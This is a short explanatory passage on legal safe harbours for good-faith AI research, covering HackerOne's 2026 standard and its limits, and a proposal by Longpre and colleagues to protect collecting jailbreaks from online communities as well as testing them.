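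In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that the standard builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers, and also covers safety research and other work on unintended behaviour. Researchers no longer have to negotiate the wording with each company, but the standard protects them only at companies that adopt it.

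A safe harbour of this kind also covers only testing the model. A researcher who collects jailbreaks from Reddit and tries them on ChatGPT may have OpenAI's permission to send them, but still needs to comply with Reddit's rules on copying posts. Anyone who studies misuse through online communities therefore needs protection for both collecting and testing. Longpre and colleagues modelled their legal proposal on an earlier one for research on social media platforms, which would protect the collecting.
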